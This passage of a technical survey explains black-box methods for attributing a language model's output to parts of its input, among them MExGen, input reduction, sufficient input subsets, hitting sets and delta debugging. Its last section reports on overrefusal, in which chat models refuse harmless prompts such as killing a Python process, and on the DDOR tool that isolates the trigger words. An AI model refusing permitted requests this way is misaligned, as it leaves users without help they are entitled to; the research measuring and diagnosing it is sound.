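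With a fixed threshold of 0.2, the search would keep both and take 86 tests, far fewer than the 512 for leave-one-out. But a threshold of zero keeps every chunk at every level, so the search would take 1,012 tests, about twice as many as leave-one-out. The best threshold depends on how many spans matter and how much, which the investigator is trying to find out.

The halfway rule has another weakness on a pipeline whose answers vary. Because the threshold is relative, the highest-scoring chunk always passes it. Even if no part of the prompt matters and the scores differ only by chance, the search still narrows to a few tokens. Repeating the first round would expose this, since a different chunk would probably score highest.

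Because HiPe discards increases in an answer's likelihood, its map leaves out text that counts against the answer and shows only text that supports it. If paragraph 120 of the staff file withdraws the memo, for example, masking it makes the wrong answer more likely, and HiPe gives that paragraph a score of zero.

### MExGen: paragraphs, sentences, phrases

A 64-token chunk may begin and end mid-sentence. MExGen, a framework that Monteiro Paes and colleagues presented at ACL 2025, divides text only at existing boundaries, such as the ends of sentences. It scores paragraphs or sentences first, then splits the few with the highest scores into phrases or words and scores those pieces. Any unit it does not split keeps its original score, so a result might contain three sentences broken into phrases and thirty left whole.

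To decide what to split, MExGen rescales the scores ξ to run from −1 to 1:

ψᵢ = 2(ξᵢ − min ξ) / (max ξ − min ξ) − 1.

It then splits unit i if ψᵢ is at least a threshold φ and among the k highest scores. Setting φ = 0 gives HiPe's halfway rule. For their smallest summarization model, Monteiro Paes and colleagues mostly used k = 3 and φ = 1/3, which is two thirds of the way from the lowest score to the highest. For larger models, they dropped the threshold and split the top quarter of the sentences. Fixing k limits the computation in advance, but with k = 3, a fourth influential sentence is not split.

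If each of the staff file's 200 paragraphs has five sentences of 20 words, leave-one-out on words would need 20,000 tests. Scoring paragraphs first takes 200 tests, splitting the best three into sentences adds 15, and splitting the best sentence into words adds 20. The total is 235, with most of the tests in the first round. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare the procedure to binary search, but the comparison holds only below the coarsest level, because the number of tests at the coarsest level still grows in proportion to the number of units.

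Liu and colleagues use the same coarse-to-fine step in AttriBoT. They also reuse activations from earlier runs and replace a large model with a smaller one. Together, the three techniques make leave-one-out scoring more than 300 times faster. Someone who can only send text to a service and read the reply can use the coarse-to-fine step but cannot reuse activations.

MExGen can use different scoring methods at each level. The simplest is leave-one-out. C-LIME masks up to two or three random units in each run, uses about five to ten runs per unit, and fits a linear model to the results. L-SHAP averages the effect of removing a unit across cases where up to two of its neighbours are also missing.

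### Turning text into a number

All of these methods need a number from each run, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues call the function that supplies it a *scalarizer*. When the model's probabilities are available, the scalarizer is the log probability of the original answer, as in the leave-one-out score of Liu and colleagues, averaged over the answer's tokens. The model only has to score the original answer, not generate a new one.

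For services that return only text, MExGen offers several ways to compare the new answer with the original, all based on smaller auxiliary models:

- *Sim* turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures the angle between the two lists.
- *BERT* uses BERTScore, which matches the answers token by token according to meaning in context.
- *BART* and *SUMM* measure how likely an auxiliary model is to write the original answer when given the new one.
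- *Log NLI* uses a model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another.

The choice of scalarizer affects the ranking of units. On news summaries, the ranking by probability had correlations of only 0.43 to 0.58 with the rankings from the five text-only scalarizers, where 1 would mean the same order. The BART and SUMM rankings had a correlation of 0.95 because both scalarizers used the same auxiliary model. The Log NLI scalarizer looks the most suitable for finding faults, since neither of the answers "15 days" and "25 days" follows from the other, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test it on errors of this kind.

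### How well MExGen did

The evaluation covered summarization of news articles from XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail, and question answering on SQuAD, whose contexts are single paragraphs from Wikipedia. The models ranged from DistilBART, with 306 million parameters, to Flan-UL2, with 20 billion. The main comparison was with PartitionSHAP, which splits a text into token spans and was given at least as many model runs as MExGen.

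Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared rankings of the same input by deleting the top-ranked units in order until a fifth of the tokens were gone and plotting how much the output changed. A larger area under this curve means the method ranked more influential units first. Areas can be compared within a row of the table, but not always between rows, because the output measure differs between some rows.

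| Data | Model | PartitionSHAP | Leave-one-out | C-LIME | L-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | DistilBART | 9.4 | 13.1 | 13.6 | 13.8 |
| XSUM | Flan-UL2 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 17.4 |
| XSUM | Llama-3-8B | 20.2 | 22.1 | 22.4 | 22.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | DistilBART | 9.7 | 13.2 | 13.5 | 14.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Flan-UL2 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Llama-3-8B | 22.1 | 26.1 | 26.4 | 26.3 |
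| SQuAD | Flan-T5-Large | 58.8 | 60.2 | 62.7 | 61.1 |
| SQuAD | Llama-3-8B | 38.5 | 54.9 | 56.4 | 57.0 |

MExGen did best in seven of eight rows. Leave-one-out was never more than 2.5 points behind the best of the three MExGen variants, and it uses only a fraction of the runs. This makes leave-one-out a sensible default within MExGen for an investigator who pays for each run, at least on texts without much redundancy.

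Asking the model which units had mattered worked less well than MExGen. When Granite-3.3-8B ranked the units for its own XSUM summaries, the area was 9.5, compared with about 19 for MExGen using probabilities. The gap was much smaller for DeepSeek-V3 on CNN/Daily Mail, where the area was 13.5 for the model's own ranking and at most 14.1 for MExGen.

The curve and MExGen's ranking both measure the effect of deleting text, so if deletion disturbs a model for reasons unrelated to the content, both will be wrong in the same way. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also asked 88 machine-learning practitioners which explanations seemed more faithful. For C-LIME's scores, 55% chose the BERT scalarizer and 35% chose log probability, the reverse of what the deletion curves favour. But the participants were judging by appearance and could not see what the model had used.

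### What to put in place of a span

The two tools also have to decide what a masked span becomes. In the staff file, the employer could do any of four things with the memo in paragraph 88:

- Delete it. This is what Monteiro Paes and colleagues do in the published MExGen. The text gets shorter and later paragraphs move up.
- Put a marker in its place. Some models learned in training to fill in masked words, so they know the marker. To a chat model it may just be a strange string.
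- Put neutral text in its place, such as a paragraph of the same length about the car park. The file stays readable and nothing moves, but the new paragraph may distract the model.
- Have a language model write a likely replacement.

For images, Cooper and colleagues found that filling a block with its own average colour beat a blurred filling, or the average of the whole image collection, by only about one percentage point. The choice of filling seems to matter more for text. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, illustrate this with a classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative. It correctly rates "It 's a masterpiece." as positive. Deleting the noun leaves "It 's a .", which is not a sentence. If the classifier happens to rate all broken sentences as negative, the importance scores reflect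 how it handles bad grammar. Almost every word in a positive review looks important because deleting it flips the label, while no word in a negative review looks important because deleting it changes nothing.

The main objection to occlusion is that a masked input is unlike anything the model saw in training, so the output may change because the input is unfamiliar rather than because information is missing. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give a medical example in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. An image classifier detected a tumour in a brain scan, but after they masked other parts of the scan, it labelled the scan "healthy", although the tumour was still fully visible.

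They measure the problem by masking many inputs at random and comparing how often the model gives each answer before and after:

bias = Σ_c P_masked(c) log [P_masked(c) / P_clean(c)],

where c runs over the possible answers. The bias is zero if the proportions stay the same. If a model says "yes" to half of the intact questions and to 80% of the masked ones, it is about 0.19. The measure detects a systematic lean towards one answer, but not damage that pushes different inputs in different directions.

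Sridhar and colleagues report that the bias gets worse as the masked share grows. This is a problem for a coarse-to-fine search, which masks the largest share in its first round and bases every later round on the result. The problem is worse for ddmin, because testing one small block masks nearly the whole input. Cutting at natural boundaries reduces the bias. If the employer deletes ten whole paragraphs from the staff file, the rest still reads like a staff file. The objection is strongest for single words and for chunks that break off mid-sentence, so MExGen's word scores deserve more suspicion than its paragraph scores.

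For a model with a fixed list of answers, Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that takes little compute. They take the model's raw scores z for the answers and fit a matrix W and a vector b so that Wz + b on masked inputs matches the model's choices on intact ones. This reduced the bias on medical images, exam questions and patient tables, but it requires the raw scores, which many text services do not return. It also corrects only the average bias across many masked inputs, so it can't show whether a particular deletion broke a particular sentence.

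### How far resampling helps

Harbecke and Alt take the fourth option, likely words from a language model, so that the classifier always receives plausible text. Their score for the word xᵢ is

r(xᵢ) = f(x) − Σ_w p(w | x without xᵢ) · f(x with w in place of xᵢ),

where f is the probability of the answer under study and p is how likely the language model considers the word w in that position. For "masterpiece", w might be "classic" or "failure". They estimated the sum from 100 sampled words per position, with BERT as the language model.

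The results differed greatly from those of plain deletion. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.52 on a sentiment task, 0.60 on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and 0.25 on judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The low figure for grammaticality is expected, since deletion often creates the kind of fault the classifier is meant to detect. The choice of replacement can therefore change which words seem responsible. The correlations can't show which method is right, and Harbecke and Alt acknowledge that no general way of evaluating explanations exists.

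One of their examples shows that resampling also changes what the score measures. A classifier rates "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as negative. "Forced" scores high only under resampling, presumably because "thoroughly condescending" is enough to keep the review negative when "forced" is removed. The sampled replacements included "cold", which left the rating negative, and "beautiful", which made a positive rating almost certain. "Beautiful" adds evidence that the original review did not contain. The high score therefore means that a different word in this position could have changed the rating, not that "forced" caused it.

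Predictable words have the opposite problem, because their scores can be too low. If the language model guesses the original word with probability q, and any other word would destroy the answer, the formula gives a score of 1 − q. An essential word that is 90% predictable from context therefore scores only 0.1.

Longer spans make both difficulties worse. A likely replacement for the memo in paragraph 88 is another leave rule with a different number. If the system then answers "20 days", the employer knows that it uses paragraph 88 but not what it would have answered without a leave rule there. Harbecke and Alt warn that the language model's errors could grow as it fills in more of the text, and that its suggestions can be grammatical but make no sense for the task. Taking 100 samples for each of 512 tokens would also require up to 51,200 runs, though identical samples could share a run.

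The little evidence from longer generated answers is discouraging. An early version of MExGen allowed a language model to supply replacements. In the published version, Monteiro Paes and colleagues report that filling in words with BERT had no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement such as an empty string, and they cite similarly mixed results from Pham and colleagues (2022).

For a pipeline that returns only text, a control run takes fewer runs than resampling. If deleting the memo changes the answer, the employer can restore it and delete an unrelated paragraph of the same length from nearby. If the answer then stays the same, that rules out the shorter file as the cause. The employer can also replace the memo with the car-park paragraph to check whether the answer still changes when the rest of the file stays in place. These two extra tests per suspect span are practical once the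 search has narrowed 200 paragraphs to three or four.

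## One minimal answer or all of them: input reduction and sufficient input subsets

HiPe and MExGen give every span a score. A search can instead return a set of spans that produces the behaviour without the rest of the input, as ddmin does, but the investigator must then decide whether one such set is enough. One study from 2018 cut each input down to a single short remnant, while another from the same year found a small set, masked it and searched again until the behaviour stopped. Both used neural networks much smaller than today's language models, but neither procedure depends on the kind of model.

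### Input reduction

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, removed words from an input one at a time. At each step they took out the word whose loss lowered the model's confidence least, and they stopped before the prediction changed. They called this *input reduction* and tried it on three tasks:

- In SQuAD, the model answers a question by picking words from a paragraph. They shortened the question and left the paragraph whole.
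- In SNLI, the model judges whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. They shortened the second sentence.
- In VQA, the model answers a question about a picture. They shortened the question.

A word's importance is its leave-one-out score, which input reduction recomputes after every removal. To save time, Feng and colleagues estimated the scores from gradients, which requires access to the model's internals. They report that the estimate selects the same words as leaving each one out, so a black-box version would work too, taking up to 12 + 11 + … + 1 = 78 runs for a twelve-word question.

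Reduction left very few words, with the average length falling from 11.5 words to 2.3 on SQuAD, from 7.5 to 1.5 on SNLI and from 6.2 to 2.3 on VQA. The model's confidence dropped slightly on the first two tasks and rose on the third. In one SQuAD paragraph, John Jacob Astor IV gives the inventor Nikola Tesla money for a lighting system, and Tesla spends it on experiments in Colorado Springs. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", which has none of the words one would expect to be important. The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

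Feng and colleagues then took 200 examples from each task, all of which the model had got right, and showed the originals to one group of people and the remnants to another. In a separate test, people chose between the remnant and the original cut to the same length by removing words at random.

| Task | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, remnant | Preferred remnant to random cut |
|---|---|---|---|
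| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 53.7% |
| SNLI, follows | 76.4 | 27.7 | 42.3% |
| SNLI, neither | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.6% |
| SNLI, contradicts | 76.2 | 60.6 | 49.9% |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 61.6% |

The SQuAD figures measure word overlap with the right answer, and the others are accuracy percentages. The case is strongest for SQuAD. On SNLI, people's accuracy fell by only 2.7 points in the "neither" class and still averaged 47% across the three classes, compared with 33% for guessing.

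Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Training increases a model's confidence in the right answer on well-formed inputs, but nothing in it lowers that confidence when an input stops making sense. Overtraining alone doesn't explain the result, because versions of the SQuAD model saved earlier in training gave similar remnants. They then trained the models further to spread probability over many answers when given a remnant. Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed. The average SQuAD remnant grew from 2.3 words to 5.0, and human accuracy on these remnants rose from 31.7 to 51.6. The question about Tesla now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?". Training the same way on randomly shortened inputs had no such effect.

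### What a nonsensical remnant shows

Given the paragraph about Tesla, the remnant "did" is a sufficient set. This doesn't show that the model ignored the other words in the original question, which may contain a second sufficient set that makes sense. A question of twelve words has 4,096 subsets, and a procedure that keeps removing words while the answer stays the same tends to find the occasional one that works by accident.

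The early steps of a reduction are more informative about the original prediction than the remnant is, because the input is still close to the original. Feng and colleagues trace the reduction of the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The accompanying paragraph gives one practice site for the Panthers and another for the Broncos. The reduction removes "Broncos" first. Without that word, nobody could tell which team the question is about, yet the model gives the same answer with about the same confidence. A single leave-one-out test on the full question is therefore enough to reveal this odd behavior.

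Even after that test, the model may never have used the team's name, or it may use the name when it is present and otherwise give a default answer, which here happens to be the right site. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" would distinguish these possibilities. If the answer changes to the Panthers' site, the model uses the name.

A default answer may explain many of the remnants. Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, repeated the experiment with the pretrained models BERT and XLNet. The remnants were as short as before, averaging 2.3 and 2.7 words on SQuAD. The most common SQuAD remnant, at 40%, was the empty string. For those questions, the paragraph alone was enough to elicit the answer, so f(∅) = 1 in the notation used here and the search should never have started.

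Longpre and colleagues also doubt that overconfidence explains the remnants. Other researchers had found that pre-trained models judge their own uncertainty better, which should have made the remnants longer and more sensible. It didn't, and BERT was more confident on the remnant than on the full question in 85% of the SQuAD cases. Quirks of one dataset don't explain the remnants well either. When a model received remnants made by a model trained on a different dataset, it closed 46.6% of the gap between its performance on randomly cut questions and its performance on full ones. Training models to be unsure about remnants lowered their scores on other datasets by 2.7 points on average, though the effect varied a lot between datasets. Longpre and colleagues conclude that the remnants may carry signals useful to the model that people can't read. This seems a fair reading of the transfer result,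 but it can hardly apply to an empty question.

A search of the staff file is likely to run into the same trouble. If it ends at a paragraph about the car park, the employer has no reason to look for a hidden "15" in it. If the model also answers "15 days" with no file at all, or with a different irrelevant paragraph in its place, the paragraph's content doesn't matter. A chat model can also reply that the file doesn't answer the question, which the SQuAD models in these experiments could not do. Each such reply counts as a 0 and keeps the search away from nonsense inputs.

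### Sufficient input subsets

The second study, *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), looks for a collection of sets. Let f(S) now be a score, such as a predicted probability, and let τ be the threshold for the decision under study. A *sufficient input subset* is a minimal set S with f(S) ≥ τ, meaning that no smaller part of S reaches the threshold. Every set in the collection S₁, …, S_K must be a sufficient input subset, and the spans outside the collection must not reach the threshold together.

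Checking all subsets is out of the question, so the procedure approximates:

1. Start from the whole input. Try masking each remaining span, mask the one whose loss leaves the score highest, and repeat until everything is masked. Write down the order.
2. Starting from the fully masked input, put spans back in reverse order, so that the last one masked returns first. Stop as soon as the score reaches τ. The restored spans form one sufficient input subset.
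3. Mask that subset for good. If the rest of the input still reaches τ, return to step 1 with the rest.

Each set that this procedure returns is 1-minimal. When only that set remained unmasked, step 1 masked the span whose removal lowered the score least, and the score fell below τ. Masking any other span in the set would therefore also have taken the score below τ. This holds even if the score isn't monotonic.

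Step 1 keeps masking after the score falls below τ because the score can recover. Carter and colleagues show a handwritten 9 for which the classifier's probability fell below the 0.7 threshold, then rose above it again after more pixels were masked. Stopping at the first drop, as input reduction does, would have returned a much larger set.

Step 1 takes 200 + 199 + … + 1 = 20,100 runs for the staff file, and each further set takes the same number or slightly fewer. The runs within a round can go in parallel, but the 200 rounds have to go one after the other.

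The main text experiment with sufficient input subsets used beer reviews. A network predicted the writer's aroma rating, between 0 and 1, from each review. For every prediction of at least 0.85, the search looked for small sets of words that were sufficient to keep it at or above 0.85. The median set held 3.9% of the review's words. Adding words in the order of their leave-one-out scores on the full review, until the prediction reached 0.85, gave a median of 5.1%, and two other scoring methods gave over 7%. Most reviews had only one or two sets. One review with three sets praised vanilla, bourbon, maple syrup and much else, so it contained plenty of separate evidence for a high rating.

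For these reviews, people had also marked the sentences about aroma. Those sentences alone often failed to preserve the prediction, and in one case the prediction fell from 0.93 to about 0.62. Testing is therefore more reliable than a reader's guess about which passage is responsible. Carter and colleagues masked each word by replacing it with the average of all the network's word vectors, which a user who can only submit text to a service cannot do. Deleting the words instead changed the predictions more.

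*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) later applied the method to images and found remnants as strange as those of Feng and colleagues. The remnants kept 5% of the pixels in small photographs of ten kinds of object. One network correctly classified 92.5% of the intact photographs and 92.5% of the remnants. Four people who looked at remnants classified 19.2% correctly.

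To test whether the remaining pixels hold real information, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on remnants alone. These networks reached 92.5% accuracy on remnants of new photographs, against 50.3% for networks trained and tested on randomly chosen pixels. The researchers take this as proof that the pixels carry valid statistical signals. However, the search chose the pixels that best supported the first network's prediction, so the pattern of surviving pixels may itself indicate the class, and the new networks could have learned to use that pattern.

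The image study also shows how much a single answer can depend on the search. For one network, the surviving pixels clustered along the bottom edge of the photographs only because of how the search broke ties between equally unimportant pixels. A faster version of the search gave a different map, although the pixels in both maps were sufficient.

The studies disagree on whether a minimal set found with one model also works for another. When Feng and colleagues fed 150 SNLI remnants to a second model, it gave the same prediction for 81.3% of them, though agreement is easier on SNLI because it has only three possible answers. In the beer reviews, sets from one network were usually not sufficient for another. In the photographs, one network classified the remnants with 94.8% accuracy, but three others reached only 26% to 29%, including one that had the same design and differed only in its training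 run. When a provider updates the model behind a product, it seems wise to treat earlier minimal sets as out of date.

### A text with two causes

Take a text of eight sentences. The behaviour occurs if sentences 3 and 6 are both present, or if sentence 8 is.

Leave-one-out scores every sentence zero, as it does with the paragraphs of the staff file.

ddmin tests sentences 1–4 (no behaviour), 5–8 (behaviour), 5–6 (no), 7–8 (yes), 7 (no) and 8 (yes). After six tests it returns {8}, which is correct and 1-minimal, and leaves out two of the three contributing sentences. Nothing in the six results hints at them.

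The behaviour persists when sentence 8 is masked, so ddmin searches the other seven sentences and returns a second answer, {3, 6}. This takes 14 more tests, including the check that the behaviour persists but not counting results reused from the first search. A final test masks sentences 3, 6 and 8 together. The behaviour disappears, so the search ends, after 21 tests in all. Leave-one-out is useless on the full text, but it would have done better than ddmin in the second round. With sentence 8 masked, it would take seven tests to single out sentences 3 and 6, and an eighth to confirm that the two suffice.

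Which set ddmin finds first depends on the sentences' positions, because halving favours single spans and spans that are close together. If the pair were sentences 1 and 2 instead of 3 and 6, the behaviour would appear in the first test, and ddmin would return {1, 2} without testing sentence 8 on its own.

### Sufficient sets and necessary sets

Someone who wants to stop the behaviour needs a necessary set, and here there are two minimal ones:

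- minimal sufficient sets: {8} and {3, 6}
- minimal necessary sets: {3, 8} and {6, 8}

Each necessary set contains at least one member of each sufficient set, because a sufficient set that lost none of its members would still produce the behaviour. A set that contains at least one member of every set in a family is a *hitting set* of the family. The minimal necessary sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient sets, and vice versa. For example, if the minimal necessary sets are {3, 8} and {6, 8}, the minimal sufficient sets are {8} and {3, 6}.

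*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) established this relation for the predictions of machine-learning models, calling the minimal sufficient sets abductive explanations and their counterparts contrastive explanations. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, traces the idea to work by Reiter and adds the corollary that an input feature belongs to some abductive explanation exactly when it belongs to some contrastive one. Listing every span that appears in at least one explanation therefore gives the same result for either kind, in this case spans 3, 6 and 8.

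An investigator who has all the sets of one kind can work out the sets of the other kind without running the pipeline again. Finding the smallest hitting set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern solvers can do it in practice.

A search can also look for a necessary set directly. The investigator runs ddmin on the set to be *removed* and counts a test as a success if the behaviour stops. On the eight sentences, this takes ten tests and returns {6, 8}, which is the more useful result for an employer who only wants the wrong answer to stop. The minimal necessary sets of the original staff file are {40, 88} and {88, 163}. The second is the one to act on, because paragraph 40 correctly puts first-year staff in grade A and the faults are in the memo and the table.

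In the logical literature, the hitting-set relation holds without further conditions because sufficiency is defined more strictly. A set is sufficient only if the prediction stays the same whatever values the other features take (*Procedure without Judgment*, 2026), so a sufficient set stays sufficient when members are added. With masking, the relation requires monotonicity. If the notice in paragraph 120 cancels the memo, {88} is still sufficient, but deleting paragraph 40 from the full file is enough to stop the error, so {40} is a necessary set that shares no member with {88}.

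*Less Is Harder Than More* (2026), a theoretical paper that is not about language models, gives a condition under which there is only one minimal sufficient set. The condition amounts to the unambiguity assumption from delta debugging. If the behaviour is also monotone, leave-one-out finds that set exactly.

### What the repeated search misses

Masking a whole set before searching again ensures that no two sets share a span. Carter and colleagues chose this to limit the number of runs and keep the collection short enough to read. But the search can miss a set that overlaps an earlier one.

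Suppose paragraph 171 of the original staff file repeats the outdated table from paragraph 163. The minimal sufficient sets are now {88}, {40, 163} and {40, 171}. The repeated search finds the memo, masks it, finds 40 and 163, and masks those. Paragraph 171 doesn't produce the error without paragraph 40, so the search stops after finding three of the four contributing paragraphs. If the employer then deletes the memo and corrects the table in 163, but keeps the grade rule because it is true, the system will answer "15 days" again because paragraph 171 still contains the outdated table.

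The guarantee that Carter and colleagues prove still holds, because masking *all* the spans in the collection stops the behaviour. But it doesn't apply if someone repairs only the spans that look wrong.

If the behaviour is monotone, every set that the search has missed must share at least one span with the collection, and a few more tests will detect any set that shares exactly one. Each test restores one span while the rest of the collection stays masked. When the employer restores paragraph 40, the error returns even though the other half of its pair is still masked, so paragraph 40 must also cause the error in combination with other unmasked text. Restoring paragraph 163 alone does not bring the error back.

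To find every minimal sufficient set, the search branches. Any further minimal set must lack at least one member of {40, 163}, so the investigator masks 163 and searches, then restores it, masks 40 and searches again. Each new set adds branches in the same way. In the eight-sentence example, this replaces the final test of the repeated search with two tests, one masking sentences 3 and 8 and the other masking 6 and 8. The behaviour is absent in both, so no third minimal sufficient set exists. The pairs masked in these tests are the two minimal necessary sets.

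### Why listing every minimal set can take too long

The branching search is short here because there are few sets. Suppose instead that an error depends on ten facts, each stated in two different paragraphs. A minimal sufficient set takes one paragraph from each pair, so 20 paragraphs give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such sets. The minimal necessary sets are just the ten pairs. With 30 facts, there would be more than a billion minimal sufficient sets.

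The counts can also be reversed. If each of ten pairs produces the error by itself, there are ten minimal sufficient sets and 1,024 minimal necessary ones.

However the tests are chosen, a list that is certain to be complete takes at least one test for each minimal sufficient set and one for each minimal necessary set, or at least 1,034 tests in both examples. Suppose the investigator tests everything except one minimal sufficient set. Every smaller part of it gives 0 and every larger set containing it gives 1, so either result for the set itself would be consistent with the other tests, and the only way to find out which is correct is to test it. The same holds for the text that remains after removing a minimal necessary set.

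Access to a model's internals can reduce the computation needed. A decision tree reaches a prediction through a chain of yes-or-no questions, and *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) gives a fast way to list all the contrastive explanations by reading the tree. It also reports that this is not possible for sufficient explanations. Black-box methods can't use this approach because they can't inspect the model's structure.

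Covering every paragraph doesn't always require the full list of sets. In the first example, one search returns ten paragraphs, one from each pair. The other ten still produce the error, so a second search returns those, and two of the 1,024 sets cover all 20 paragraphs. In the second example, full coverage takes ten searches. Repeated search works well in both extremes but fails on files like the one with the copied table, where several causes depend on the same span.

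### Minimal sets for language models

Recent work has extended minimal sets to language models, mostly finding one set at a time. *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022) applied sufficient input subsets to models for program code. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) reduced the worked examples in a prompt to a minimal subset.

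*Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) applies the idea to reasoning traces, the steps a model writes before its answer. A *minimal core* is the smallest subset of steps that preserves the answer. The paper considers two standards for this. Preserving only the final answer can be tested on black-box models, but two subsets can lead to the same answer with very different confidence. Preserving the full probability distribution is stricter and requires a model that reports probabilities. Because a trace can have several cores, the paper measures their size and how many steps are individually necessary, and doesn't claim to recover the one true line of reasoning.

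*Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to find all the minimal sets, but its sets consist of components inside the network, where different groups can produce the same behaviour. The method therefore doesn't help someone who sees only inputs and outputs.

*Procedure without Judgment* has small language models do the search. A model receives one case and the decision on it, but not the rule behind the decision. For up to 30 turns it can query the decision in another case, or whether a given set of features is sufficient, and it then submits one set as its answer. The main score is the share of attempts in which that set is one of the minimal sufficient sets, which an exact program has listed in advance. In the eight-sentence example, either {8} or {3, 6} would be correct, but {3, 6, 8} would count as wrong even though it is the only answer with full coverage.

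## Finding the words that trigger a needless refusal

Chat models trained to refuse dangerous requests sometimes also refuse harmless ones that look similar, which researchers call *overrefusal*. For example, a model may refuse to answer "How do I kill a python process running in the background?" because of the word "kill", even though the user only wants to stop a program on their own computer. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces the problem to training. The harmful requests that teach a model to refuse also contain ordinary wording, and the model learns to react to that wording too. Ordinary wording can therefore trigger a refusal even when the prompt contains a more alarming word.

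*DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses ddmin to search for the words responsible for a refusal. The tool, whose name is short for Delta Debugging for OverRefusal, only sends prompts and reads replies. Here f(S) = 1 means the model refuses a prompt made up of the spans in S, and the search returns a 1-minimal set of spans. For the Python question, it returns the single word "kill", and the model answers when "terminate" replaces that word.

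Zhou and colleagues tested DDOR on six models, mainly with two collections of prompts meant to provoke needless refusals. XSTest contains 250 handwritten safe prompts. OR-Bench contains harmful prompts that language models rewrote to be harmless but still look harmful, and they used its hard set of 1,319 prompts.

### From sentences to words

DDOR first treats each sentence as a span, which keeps the early tests readable. Once a single sentence is left, it splits that sentence into words and continues the search. If the refusal occurs only when two sentences appear together, DDOR splits neither into words.

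The search only removes blocks and never tests a small block alone, like the version of ddmin in The Fuzzing Book. The Python question is one sentence, so the search begins with its 11 words. Suppose the model refuses every version that contains "kill" and answers all the others:

| Test | Words kept | f |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | python process running in the background? | 0 |
| 2 | How do I kill a | 1 |
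| 3 | I kill a | 1 |
| 4 | kill a | 1 |
| 5 | a | 0 |
| 6 | kill | 1 |

Zhou and colleagues grouped 994 fragments that DDOR had found with GPT-5 and report that all of them concern safety, with topics from forged documents to malware. These fragments make more sense than remnants like "did" from the input-reduction experiments. But OR-Bench prompts are designed to be full of alarming words, so words picked at random would often look relevant too. Comparing DDOR's fragments with random ones of the same length would show how much the search adds.

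### A language model as the judge

A refusal is harder to recognise than a browser crash, because a model can decline part of a request, hedge, or reply with a clarifying question. DDOR uses a second, much smaller model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, to label each reply as a refusal or not. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the refusal labels in this model's training data came from a vote among larger Qwen models, so the smaller model may repeat their mistakes.

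To check the judge, three safety experts labelled 400 replies from DDOR's searches. The judge had labelled 200 of them as refusals and 200 as non-refusals. The experts' majority verdict differed on six, all of which the judge had labelled as refusals. This gives the judge an F1 score of 0.985, which combines the share of its refusal labels that are correct with the share of real refusals that it labels as such.

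Six errors in 400 is a good result, but in all six the judge labeled a reply a refusal when it wasn't. This kind of error makes the search discard words that matter and never restore them, which is more harmful than a missed refusal, where the search only keeps some words it could have dropped. The search on the Python question relied on four refusal verdicts. If each had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be 11%. Reading the model's reply to the final fragment is a quick way to catch some of these errors.

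Short fragments are also hard to judge. A sensible reply to the bare word "kill" is to ask for clarification, and where the search ends depends on whether that counts as a refusal. Under the judging rules in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), such a reply is ambiguous, but an evasive reply with no content is a refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared another judge, WildGuard, with human annotators on XSTest replies. Where the annotators agreed with each other, WildGuard matched them 96.3% of the time, and a search for typical refusal phrases matched them 90.0% of the time. The annotators disagreed about replies that asked for clarification or gave partial help.

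Counting partial refusals can change the results a lot. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) sorted replies by hand and found that DeepSeek-R1 fully refused 1.2% of their safe prompts and partly refused another 2.7%, so its refusal rate more than triples if both count.

Some services mark refusals with a machine-readable code, which makes a judge unnecessary. *GlobeBench* (2026) reports that four Claude models refused between 41% and 80% of its items, and that every refusal came with such a code and a stated reason from Anthropic, the models' developer. Checking the code is cheaper and more reliable than using a judge. A judge that reads only text might miss these refusals. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), 266 of the model's 305 refusals on one set of medical questions contained no text. An investigator who counts empty replies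 as 0 would record each of those as "no refusal".

A judge that recognises refusals well may still be bad at related tasks. When Zhou and colleagues asked the same Qwen3Guard model whether *prompts* were safe, it labelled 75% of the safe ones unsafe.

### What halving saves on short prompts

DDOR needed 10.57 calls per prompt on XSTest and 17.66 on OR-Bench. The prompts average 8.45 and 18.43 words, so leave-one-out on single words would take about as many calls. Halving sends less text because most of its test prompts are short, though the difference hardly matters for one-sentence prompts. On OR-Bench, the prompts sent during a search added up to 9.34 times the length of the original, while leave-one-out would send about 17 times the original length.

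MacIver (2019), in *Notes on Test-Case Reduction*, points out that delta debugging can take up to twice as many tests as a plain greedy pass when little of the input can be removed. A greedy pass tries deleting each span in turn and keeps every deletion that preserves the behaviour. If all eight words of a prompt are necessary, DDOR runs 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 tests to establish this, while a greedy pass runs eight.

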